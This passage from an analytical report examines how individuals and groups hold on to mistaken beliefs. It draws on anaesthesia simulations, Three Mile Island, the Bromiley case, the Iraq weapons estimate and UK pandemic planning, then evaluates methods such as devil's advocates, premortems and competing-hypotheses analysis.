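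Clinicians may not always hold on to a wrong first impression. *The impact of the framing effect on performance* randomised doctors to hear one of two handovers, one of them misleading, before a simulated anaesthetic emergency. The misleading version made no difference to how long they took to reach the correct diagnosis. The researchers note that their other measures would need a larger study, and a small trial could easily miss a modest effect on diagnosis time too.

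### Puzzles and moods

Psychologists can also produce fixation with a puzzle. In *No simple fix for fixation errors*, Fioratou, Flin and Glavin (2010) drew lessons for anaesthesia from experiments on the cheap necklace problem. The solver has four chains of three links each and must join them into a closed necklace for 15 cents. Opening a link costs two cents and closing one costs three. Most people first think of joining the chains end to end, but that requires opening and closing four links, which costs 20 cents. The solution, as Big Think explains, is to take one chain apart and use its three links to join the other three chains. That costs exactly 15 cents, but the first step seems to move the solver further from a finished necklace.

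In a related experiment, Fioratou and Cowley, in *Insightful thinking*, let some people handle real chain links while others drew their attempts on paper. Those with real links succeeded significantly more often, which fits the idea that acting on a problem produces cues that thinking about it doesn't. But the puzzle remained hard for them, so handling the objects was not enough, just as a fixated resident can repeat a treatment without learning from it.

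The necklace puzzle is only loosely comparable to a medical emergency. A necklace does not get worse while the solver thinks, and it gives no false signs of improvement. The solver is stuck on an unnoticed assumption about which moves are allowed, whereas a clinician holds on to a diagnosis as evidence builds up against it. The solver also works alone, so the puzzle can only help explain how one person becomes fixated.

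In *Positive affect is associated with reduced fixation in a realistic medical simulation* (Crane, Brouwers and colleagues, 2017), twelve practising anaesthetists rated how often they had felt various emotions over the previous three days, then treated a simulated patient who deteriorated rapidly. The right response was to cut an airway through the front of the neck, a step nobody took for Elaine Bromiley, who died in England in 2005 after her anaesthetists could not get a tube into her windpipe. Independent raters judged anaesthetists who had felt positive emotions more often to be less fixated, and these anaesthetists also noticed the falling oxygen and made the cut sooner. Negative emotions made no difference.

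With 12 people, a rank correlation has to be nearly 0.6 to reach statistical significance, so these findings are tentative. Crane and colleagues also found the pattern for emotions during the simulation, but anaesthetists may have felt better because they were handling the crisis well. The ratings from the days before avoid that problem, although confident and skilled anaesthetists may enjoy their work more.

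### Speaking up in the operating room

None of this research shows what happens when a colleague notices that something is wrong. The best-known simulation of that is *Speaking up is Related to Better Team Performance in Simulated Anesthesia Inductions* (Kolbe, Burtscher and colleagues, 2012). Thirty-one anaesthesia nurses and 31 residents worked in pairs to put a mannequin to sleep and place a breathing tube. The researchers added small complications, such as a slow heartbeat. Two observers measured the share of time each person spent speaking up, meaning questioning, correcting or clarifying what the pair was doing. Two experienced anaesthetists scored the technical work from a checklist. Neither the observers nor the anaesthetists knew the hypotheses.

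Pairs performed better when the nurse spoke up more, which explained 18% of the variation in performance (a correlation of about 0.42). Residents' speaking up explained 19% but narrowly missed significance. With 31 pairs, a single predictor that explained 19% would have been significant, so the researchers must have used a more complicated equation for the residents. The study is therefore weak evidence that speaking up matters more when nurses do it than when doctors do.

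In the recordings, when one member spoke up, the other usually explained what they were doing or changed it. For example, a resident might give new instructions, and a nurse might offer help. Speaking up could plausibly improve performance this way, but the study can't show that it did, because nurses who know more may both speak up more and do better work.

Kolbe says in Medical Xpress' *Speaking up improves anaesthesiological treatment, study finds* (2012) that nurses and doctors often stay silent because they are not certain they are right, the hierarchy discourages them, or they fear consequences such as damage to a working relationship. She adds that people speak up more often if the doctor in charge invites comments before the procedure begins, and that clinicians can learn to voice criticism. Of these reasons, uncertainty matters most when a diagnosis is wrong, since the signs of an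 unusual problem are rarely clear and the person who notices one may have no better explanation.

The study of team mental models and monitoring by Burtscher and colleagues included some of the same anaesthetists as the study by Kolbe and colleagues, who note that the two analyses share some raw data. The two studies therefore don't count as independent findings in favour of teams that check one another.

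### One doctor's fixation or the whole team's?

These simulations give good evidence that individual clinicians fixate, but very little about whether teams do so together. Rudolph studied one resident at a time and classified what each said and did. Morrison and colleagues describe the operating room as "fully equipped and staffed", but don't say who the staff were or whether they were free to disagree. If the staff were following a script, their silence doesn't show whether a real team would have shared the mistake. Rudolph links fixation to "self-sealing" conversation, which shuts out corrective information, but this concerns the resident's side of the conversation. A doctor can fail to ask a useful question even if everyone else in the room knows the answer.

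The pairs in the speaking-up study were real participants who could disagree, but the complications were minor and there was no wrong diagnosis to hold on to. The study therefore measures speaking up, which might break a shared fixation, but not the fixation itself.

More recent simulations have paid closer attention to teams. *From communication to action*, a 2025 analysis, examined how anaesthesia teams talked during simulated malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs that raises body temperature and carbon dioxide output. The researchers recorded how quickly each team gave the antidote and whether the surgeon had to prompt the diagnosis. A surgeon who prompts the diagnosis corrects the team's mistake rather than sharing it. The exercises were also meant to certify individual anaesthetists, so the measures focused on the person in charge.

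A 2024 study of nursing and medical students, *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training*, describes a nursing student asking whether a critically ill child's airway might be misplaced. The medical student leading the team replied that the airways were open, without suggesting a way to check. In several of the videos, the nursing students had much more experience of treating children, so a leader who relied on rank would sometimes have dismissed the better-informed person. One exchange among students is only an illustration, but it shows that a team member can voice a doubt without it having any effect.

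Attitudes seem less of an obstacle to speaking up than they once were, at least among younger doctors. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, a 2026 survey of anaesthesiology trainees, about nine in ten rejected the idea that junior staff should not question senior decisions. However, almost half disagreed that the person in charge at their own hospital usually says the plan aloud and makes sure that others have understood it, and staff can't question a diagnosis they haven't heard.

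Bringing in another person can help. *Simulation based Assessment*, a study of board-certified anaesthesiologists at eight simulation centres, found that those who called for help performed better, and so did their teams. However, the good performers may have been quicker to call for help, so the call may not explain the better performance.

What the newcomer knows probably matters more than their presence. Morrison and colleagues did not model a second person, but their equations suggest how one could make things worse. Suppose the adaptive doctor gives her diagnosis a plausibility of 0.8, and every test contradicts it. Working alone, she lowers the plausibility to 0.55 and begins to doubt. Now suppose a colleague who heard the same handover agrees with her, and she gives this agreement as much weight as all the tests together. Her cues then average 0.5, and she lowers the plausibility only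 to 0.78. The colleague's agreement cancels most of the tests' effect without adding any information. A simulation could test this by giving two real participants the same misleading handover and comparing them with people working alone.

A colleague with a different view of the patient can do the reverse. In a real case published by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, an anaesthesia clinician was struggling to ventilate a patient, probably because a surgical retractor, an instrument that holds tissue out of the way, was pressing on the windpipe. The clinician and the surgeon identified the retractor through quick exchanges, and moving it probably solved the problem.

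## Accident investigations and public inquiries

Unlike researchers who run simulations, accident investigators have to work out what happened from instrument records, documents and the memories of people who now know how it ended. But they can study crews and institutions that have years of shared history and face real threats. Investigators have looked closely at mistaken beliefs in two small crews, one at a nuclear plant and one in an operating room, and in two whole institutions, the American intelligence agencies and the British system for pandemic planning.

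### Three Mile Island: a reactor that looked too full

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape. The operators believed the system held too much water, so they turned down the pumps that were replacing the lost water.

The operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor's pressure steady. Water in the reactor is at 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit and stays liquid only under high pressure (*An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened*, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979). If the pressurizer fills completely with water, which operators call "going solid", the cushion of steam disappears and pressure becomes hard to control. Operators also used its water level to judge how much water the whole system held. That normally works,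 but the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. Water rose towards the opening, so the gauge showed a high level while the reactor was losing water.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators cut the flow of the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the reactor core uncovered for long periods and severely damaged it. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with a valve stuck open.

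The operators had evidence against their belief, because the pressure was falling while the coolant temperature stayed constant, which should have suggested a leak. But an indicator light misled them. It showed only that the valve's electrical power was off, and they took it to mean that the valve had shut. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, but the operators took over four hours to realise that they should have kept the pumps running. The plant's managers and engineers also had trouble working out what was happening, so involving more people did not quickly produce a better explanation.

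The operators had done better than the national average in the licensing process, according to BTW Media, so lack of ability doesn't explain the mistake. Their training, examinations and procedures had not prepared them for this situation. Operators at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant from the same manufacturer, had already made the same mistake in September 1977. Their relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the level in the pressurizer rose, and they stopped the pumps six minutes into the event, "as they were trained to do", Devanney writes in *A Little Background*. They then closed a backup valve, and the core was unharmed.

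Two crews at different plants made the same error in the same order, which points to a shared source rather than pressure within either crew. The record of the Davis-Besse incident was the best warning, but it did not change what the operators at Three Mile Island did eighteen months later. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* goes further and argues that the operators' errors all came after the plant had entered conditions that no one then understood. That may be too generous, since the operators could see the pressure falling, but it is a fair objection to blaming the crew alone.

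### Elaine Bromiley: the nurses who knew

In the Bromiley case, some of the people present had the right answer. Elaine Bromiley, aged 37, went into a private clinic in England on 29 March 2005 for a planned sinus operation. *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (Harmer, 2005) reports that after the anaesthetic took effect, the clinicians could not insert a laryngeal mask, a device that sits over the opening of the windpipe, and could hardly get any air into her lungs. Her blood oxygen saturation fell to 40%, when a healthy person's is above 95%. When they tried to pass a breathing tube instead, they could not see her larynx.

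Anaesthetists call this situation "can't intubate, can't ventilate", and the last resort in their guidelines is to open an airway through the front of the neck. Two consultant anaesthetists and a surgeon, all experienced, kept trying to place the tube. Nurses recognised the emergency and had the alternative ready, but Harmer found that they could not make themselves heard.

The doctors correctly recognised that their patient was short of oxygen, but they were wrong about what to do next. They kept acting as if another attempt would succeed. One failed attempt is weak evidence against that, since the next may go better. The stronger evidence was how long they had been trying and how low her oxygen had fallen, but people absorbed in a difficult task easily lose track of both. The doctors did not abandon their belief that the next attempt would work in time to save her, and she died.

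The agreement was among three senior people rather than the whole team. A comparison of everyone's mental models that morning would probably have shown little similarity, with the nurses' models closer to the experts' than the doctors' were. The nurses were in a similar position to the junior operator who hears the pump. Unlike the operator, they had the facts and were confident in them, but they lacked the standing to make the doctors stop.

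Elaine Bromiley's death doesn't prove that her doctors decided badly, because patients also die after good decisions. HSSIB's *Investigation report*, from the body that investigates safety in the English health service, describes a patient named Ethan with Hunter syndrome, a metabolic disease that can make the airway hard to manage. His team followed the guidance and made an emergency opening in his neck, but he died too. Judging by outcome alone would make his team look as much at fault as hers. His illness made the procedure unusually difficult, though, so his case doesn't suggest that she would have died anyway.

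### Iraq's weapons: a presumption across many agencies

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, which is supposed to be their most authoritative judgement on a subject. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). The United States invaded in March 2003. By the following summer, nobody had found such weapons (PBS, 2004).

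The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's unanimous *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the major judgements in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. This is a stronger finding than showing that the judgements turned out to be false, because it compares them with the intelligence the agencies had at the time.

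The committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme, and called the result "group think". According to its conclusions, which OnTheIssues reprints, analysts, intelligence collectors and managers read ambiguous evidence as proof and ignored or played down evidence against the presumption. The agencies had formal procedures for challenging assumptions but did not use them. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reports that the agencies treated unclear satellite photographs and intercepted messages as compelling, relied on dubious defectors, and discarded information that did not fit.

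The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in part, recording in the estimate that it did not find the case for a revived nuclear programme compelling. But the committee found that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties behind their judgements to policymakers, so readers could think the evidence was stronger than it was. The presumption collapsed only after the invasion it had helped to justify. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received accurate information.

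Janis's strict test for groupthink was for a single close group, whereas this presumption was spread across many agencies. It resembles fixation combined with a shared dependence on poor sources. The agencies had no human sources of their own reporting on Iraqi weapons after 1998, so analysts at different agencies could reach the same wrong conclusion from the same limited evidence.

Calling the problem "group think" also placed the fault inside the agencies. The Heritage Foundation noted that the report offered no evidence of political influence on the analysis, but also that the committee did not examine its own oversight of the agencies. In FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, Jay Rockefeller, a senior Democrat on the committee, later said that the administration repeatedly presented as fact what the intelligence did not support. Both explanations could be true,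 since analysts may have convinced themselves while politicians overstated even what the analysts believed, but only the first is a failure of a group's thinking.

### How Britain prepared for influenza

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed that the United Kingdom was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, concluded that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Baroness Hallett chairs the public inquiry into Covid-19, which can legally demand documents and testimony. Her first report covers only the preparation, and later ones examine how governments handled the pandemic.

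British planners shared the assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza, or similar enough to it for the same plan to work, an idea known as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They also assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so the government's job was to cope with the sick and the dead.

The first assumption is clear in the national risk assessments. Officials described a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each type of danger, and only two scenarios covered infectious disease in people.

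| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: other casualties | New disease other than influenza: deaths | New disease other than influenza: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, over 225,000 deaths in the United Kingdom had been officially attributed to Covid-19, more than a thousand times the 2019 figure for a new disease and a little over a quarter of the figure for influenza.

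The low estimates for a new disease were based on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee advised the health department that an outbreak of that kind was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The department still used SARS as the only basis for the scenario, so the planning documents gave a figure of 200 deaths.

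The government's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, considered it almost certainly impossible to contain a new virus abroad or on arrival. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die without effective treatment, or about 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. The aim was to "cope with" up to 315,000 additional deaths in the first 15 weeks, while healthy people carried on with their normal lives for as long as possible. Hallett points out that people who said Britain was well prepared meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale, not prevent them.

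Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than planning for influenza rather than a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed that planners had failed to consider prevention, and Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said that he "half" agreed. If they are right, adding a coronavirus scenario would not have been enough, because planners who still thought the virus unstoppable would have planned to cope with deaths rather than prevent them.

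### What the exercises rehearsed

The large exercises the government used to test its plans show most clearly how joint preparation can entrench a mistake. Exercise Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, prisons and local emergency groups. It was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic affecting up to half the population and causing 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

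By the seventh week, the virus was already everywhere, so participants had no chance to try stopping it. The exercise tested how well the organisations would carry out the plan, including whether hospitals, care homes and mortuaries would cope. It could not test the plan's main assumption, that the virus was unstoppable, because that was built into the scenario.

Cygnus concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not meet the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, and it drew 22 detailed lessons. Four months later, a committee of ministers met to discuss pandemic influenza but did not mention that central conclusion. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons still needed work.

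Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, came much closer to challenging the doctrine. In its scenario, three patients arrived in hospital with MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people to control MERS the year before, and discussed isolating people in hotels. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing, a paper on the South Korean outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned these actions to anyone. Some were partly completed, but the paper on South Korea and the planning for quarantine were not.

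Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could spread as widely as influenza. People planning for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases knew about tracing and isolating contacts, while pandemic planners thought about disease on an enormous scale, and Britain needed both in 2020.

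### Where the warnings went

Many people had doubts and put them in writing. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the national public health laboratories, warned that another SARS outbreak might not be controllable and that the country needed contact tracers, isolation beds and more laboratories. Sir Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that the risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention. He repeated this to officials twice the next year, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

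The ministers who met after Cygnus also had some of the right ideas. They asked for planning for pandemics with different characteristics and for work on more radical ways to control transmission. Two months later, a new board of officials drew up a work plan that included neither. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

In the Bay of Pigs meetings, Schlesinger withheld his strongest objections. In Britain, by contrast, advisers told the prime minister their doubts and ministers asked for the right work, but doubts recorded in one meeting's minutes were left out of the next group's list of tasks. Encouraging people to speak up more would not have solved this problem. Someone needed the duty to answer each objection and the authority to change the plan.

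Some experts held back, but mainly because nobody asked them. Sir Peter Horby, who chaired the advisory group on new respiratory viruses, said that the health department decided what the group discussed and did not encourage it to go further. Wendy Barclay, another member, said that the group's agenda left no time for "the unexpected". Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, a former chair, thought that an advisory committee should keep to its brief. Whitty suggested that experts spend about a fifth of their time on questions the government had not asked, and Hallett agreed that they need this freedom.

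Lack of resources also mattered. Staff moved from pandemic work to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, although the work that followed Cygnus was already far behind schedule. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the risk assessments, said that it did not have the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. So Britain had a mistaken picture of the next pandemic and had not finished preparing even for the one it expected. One weakness that Cygnus had exposed, social care's inability to take in extra patients, would have been dangerous in either pandemic.

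Most of the damage from relying on a single view of the danger came after people recognised, in early 2020, that this view was wrong. Governments abandoned the 2011 strategy, which Hancock later called "woefully inadequate", instead of adapting it, but they had no alternative ready. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve. The Treasury had not planned for asking everyone to stay at home, and officials had to build mass testing and contact tracing from nothing.

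### What the preparation still got right

Influenza was and remains the greatest predictable threat from any pathogen, so it was reasonable to plan for it. Hallett criticises the planners for leaving out every other threat on that scale. She also accepts her experts' view that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19, and she warns that false alarms also do harm.

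Some of the preparation was useful even though the disease was different. By January 2020 officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. The programme for small outbreaks, which grew out of the response to Ebola, worked at the scale it was built for. The country never ran out of protective equipment nationally, according to the health department's most senior official, although some places had shortages. Even Operation Yellowhammer helped, because it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and a better understanding of supply chains.

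Mostly general capacity, such as staff, stocks and draft laws, carried over, but the specific forecast did not. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, also recommended building general capabilities instead of a detailed response to every possible threat. His advice is relevant to plans for an AI crisis too.

South Korea and Taiwan quickly expanded testing and isolated contacts in 2020 because they had built up that capacity after MERS and SARS. That was good preparation, but they were also lucky. Like Britain, which wrote its strategy after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, they had prepared for the kind of disease they had last faced, and in their case the next one happened to resemble it. Unlike Britain, they also believed that people could halt a virus with the right infrastructure. That belief would have been worth testing in Britain even if the next pandemic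 had been influenza.

### How much inquiries can prove

All four cases were investigated because they ended badly, so they have the same weakness as Janis's fiascos. In the invented figures below, 1,000 crews face an emergency in each of two worlds.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Crews that agreed | 800 | 400 |
| Failures among them | 40 (5%) | 40 (10%) |
| Crews that were divided | 200 | 600 |
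| Failures among them | 30 (15%) | 30 (5%) |
| Share of all failures in which the crew had agreed | 57% | 57% |

If 70 of 1,000 crews fail and investigators find that 40 of the 70 had agreed, agreement could either protect crews or double their risk of failure. To know which, investigators would also need to find out how many of the 930 crews that did not fail had agreed.

Warnings are selected in a similar way. The Covid inquiry gathered more than 18,000 relevant documents, and anyone who searches that many for people who foresaw trouble will find some. The same archives must contain warnings of disasters that never happened. At least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities, so officials had many other dangers to consider. In 2023 Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness, said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020, but by then he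 knew one had happened. To judge whether officials should have listened to Walport, one would need to know how often equally insistent advisers had been wrong.

Hindsight weakens some kinds of inquiry evidence more than others. Later events didn't change what was written in Walport's 2013 letter or in the scenarios with 200 deaths, so findings based on them are more reliable than a witness's memory of having been uneasy. The Senate committee's comparison of the estimate with the intelligence behind it is reliable for the same reason. Judgements of what people should have noticed, as at Three Mile Island, are the most vulnerable to hindsight, because the reader already knows which gauge to look at.

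The word "groupthink" adds little to this. Hallett writes in her summary that groupthink "often" undermined the advice to ministers, but the chapter on advice lists it as something that "may" have affected that advice. Civil Service World reported that some former senior politicians, including David Cameron and George Osborne, blamed groupthink and that other witnesses did not. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* defines it as people in a group tending "to think about the same things in the same way", which is close to the definition of a shared mental model. The Inquiry's definition leaves out pressure to agree and whether the group is right, so it would apply just as well to the best infantry teams in Lim and Klein's study.

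A fair comparison would need groups that were just as unanimous but turned out to be right. British pandemic planning offers one rough example. Britain had ranked influenza as its greatest civil emergency risk since 2005, and when an influenza pandemic came in 2009, an independent review by Dame Deirdre Hine called the response "proportionate and effective". Planners shared much the same belief before the failure in 2020, and the main difference was which virus arrived. An inquiry into the 2009 pandemic alone might have praised them for agreeing on the right threat. But swine flu was mild, so 2009 was not a hard test, and Hine thought a more severe pandemic would have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. The success may even have strengthened the planners' belief, much as each safe flight made damage to the space shuttle's seals look more normal.

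Researchers could do this properly by choosing cases before they know the outcomes. To study institutions, they could take every danger listed in an old national risk assessment, use documents from the time to measure how much the experts agreed about each one, and only then look up what happened. To study crews, hospitals could record every difficult airway case, including those that ended well, and assessors could rate how much the team agreed from a recording that stops before the outcome. Both studies would also need divided groups that faced the same kind of danger.

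## Trials of methods meant to break false agreement

The Senate's inquiry into the Iraq estimate can't show whether the agencies' unused procedures for challenging assumptions would have helped. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving a method to some people and not others, then comparing results.

A method may make a team talk longer, list more objections or feel less sure without improving its choice. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes judging such methods by calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. People are well calibrated if things they call 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time. If a crew is 90% confident in its diagnoses, dropping to 70% improves its calibration if it is right 60% of the time, but worsens it if it is right 90% of the time. Several of these trials report lower confidence as a success, but it is an improvement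 only if the team was too confident to begin with. Even good calibration may not be enough, since a crew can become suitably unsure of its diagnosis and still take the wrong action, such as switching off the pumps.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone the leader appoints to argue against the favoured plan, whatever the appointee's own opinion. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, the critic must also offer an alternative. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. This result concerns individuals, and a committee that has already agreed on a course may be harder to move.

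Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether an appointed critic is as effective as someone who believes the objection. An earlier experiment had suggested otherwise, because the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. But listeners in that experiment did not know what the advocate really thought, so the new one included three kinds of advocate: one known to agree with the side they had to argue, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. An authentic dissenter led people to more and better solutions than any of the three.

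An assigned devil's advocate who believed the argument, and whose listeners knew it, still had less effect than a dissenter without an assignment. Being assigned the role seems to weaken the challenge. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with a person who is pretending. This explains the result for the insincere advocate better than for the sincere one. Perhaps listeners discount anything they expect someone to say as part of a job.

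Schwenk and Nemeth's results are compatible, since Schwenk compares a devil's advocate with no critic and Nemeth compares one with a true dissenter. A devil's advocate is probably better than nothing and worse than a true dissenter. A leader can't order anyone to disagree sincerely but can choose members who already disagree, which fits the better results of hidden-profile groups that started out divided. If everyone available believes the same thing, an appointed critic may be the only option.

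### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein promoted the premortem as a way to make doubt safe to express. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he argued that projects often fail because people are reluctant to voice reservations during planning. Collins describes the steps in *The premortem*. The leader presents the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out from politeness. Starting with the project manager, members take turns reading out one reason until they have shared them all, and the manager then revises the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member pointed out that software for planning air campaigns would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

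Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for it by 30%. Collins points out that people in the experiment produced about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza using one of five methods, including a premortem. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell which level of confidence was right. A real team might feel it had dealt with an objection after only writing down an answer to it.

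Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring quality. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also more likely to name the unexpected problems that the original planners had missed. Finding those problems is a better test than counting reasons, but the study had only about twenty teams and needs repeating.

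Only one of the premortem experiments scored what happened when teams acted on their plans. Fifty-two Army cadets worked in teams through six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the usual military way of checking a plan. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and took no longer to plan or finish. The result is promising but needs to be reproduced, because the experiment was part of a master's thesis and 52 cadets make only a few teams.

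Other trials suggest that premortems often don't change what people do. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four experiments with 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Compared mainly with people who imagined succeeding, those who did a premortem became less confident, but they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams making computer games over a year. The teams named an average of 17.8 reasons for failure, often including the complexity of the game, but few simplified their designs. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina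 and concluded that they greatly improved the identification of risks, but this too is based on what teams found rather than how their projects fared.

The premortem helps people voice doubts they have kept to themselves. It should do less for a team that shares a false belief, because members will imagine only failures that fit their beliefs. If British pandemic planners had been asked in 2016 to explain how their influenza plan had failed, they would probably have listed full mortuaries and overwhelmed care homes. Fewer would have written that the virus could have been contained. However, premortem teams in the torpedo experiment did find surprises, which is some evidence against this worry.

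### Writing judgements down first

A simpler method uses only the silent step of the premortem. Before anyone speaks, each member writes down a diagnosis and how likely it is, so the senior operator's opinion can't shape the junior's first answer.

The evidence that premortems work better when people do them alone than in groups is mostly indirect. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, cite a meta-analysis in which people brainstorming in groups produced fewer unique ideas than people working alone. Their own experiment, with 43 students assessing a university's response to a security breach, found no significant difference in confidence between individual and group premortems, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

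There is better evidence on how an organisation can use separate judgements once it has them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly. For example, if an analyst gives a leak 70% and a faulty sensor 50%, when exactly one of them must be the cause, the total is 120% and the nearest consistent pair is 60% and 40%. They then averaged the adjusted figures across analysts. Together the two steps cut the average error by 61%.

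Averaging works by cancelling errors, so it helps less when people make the same ones. If r is the correlation between the errors of n equally good judges, the squared error of their average, as a share of one judge's, is

r + (1 − r)/n

Averaging the estimates of five judges whose errors are independent cuts the error variance to 20% of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 60%, and if the errors are perfectly correlated, averaging doesn't reduce it at all. An agency whose analysts all rely on the same defectors would therefore gain little from averaging their estimates.

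Written verdicts could end a discussion early, as agreement did in the hidden-profile experiments. A crew would probably do better if each person wrote down what they had seen or heard before writing a diagnosis, so that the group learns of details such as an odd pump sound before anyone counts votes.

Individuals can also learn to assign more cautious probabilities to what they write. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They each estimated how likely 30 to 40 statements about world affairs were to be true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. A random subset first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier officials had been.

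Friedman scored the answers by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The officials who had read the account scored 0.274 and the others 0.291. Both groups did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question, but two minutes of reading closed about 40% of the difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so the effect may fade. Friedman also notes that group discussion can reduce, preserve or amplify the overconfidence of individuals.

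### Competing hypotheses and red teams

Intelligence agencies call their formal methods structured analytic techniques. One of the most widely promoted is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, lists the evidence, and marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. For the control room the grid might look like this:

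| Evidence | Leak | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure alarm | Fits | Fits |
| Rising temperature | Fits | Does not fit |
| Second alarm | Fits | Does not fit |

The first row doesn't help to choose between the explanations, so the analyst sets it aside. The other two rows count against the sensor explanation, so the grid favours a leak.

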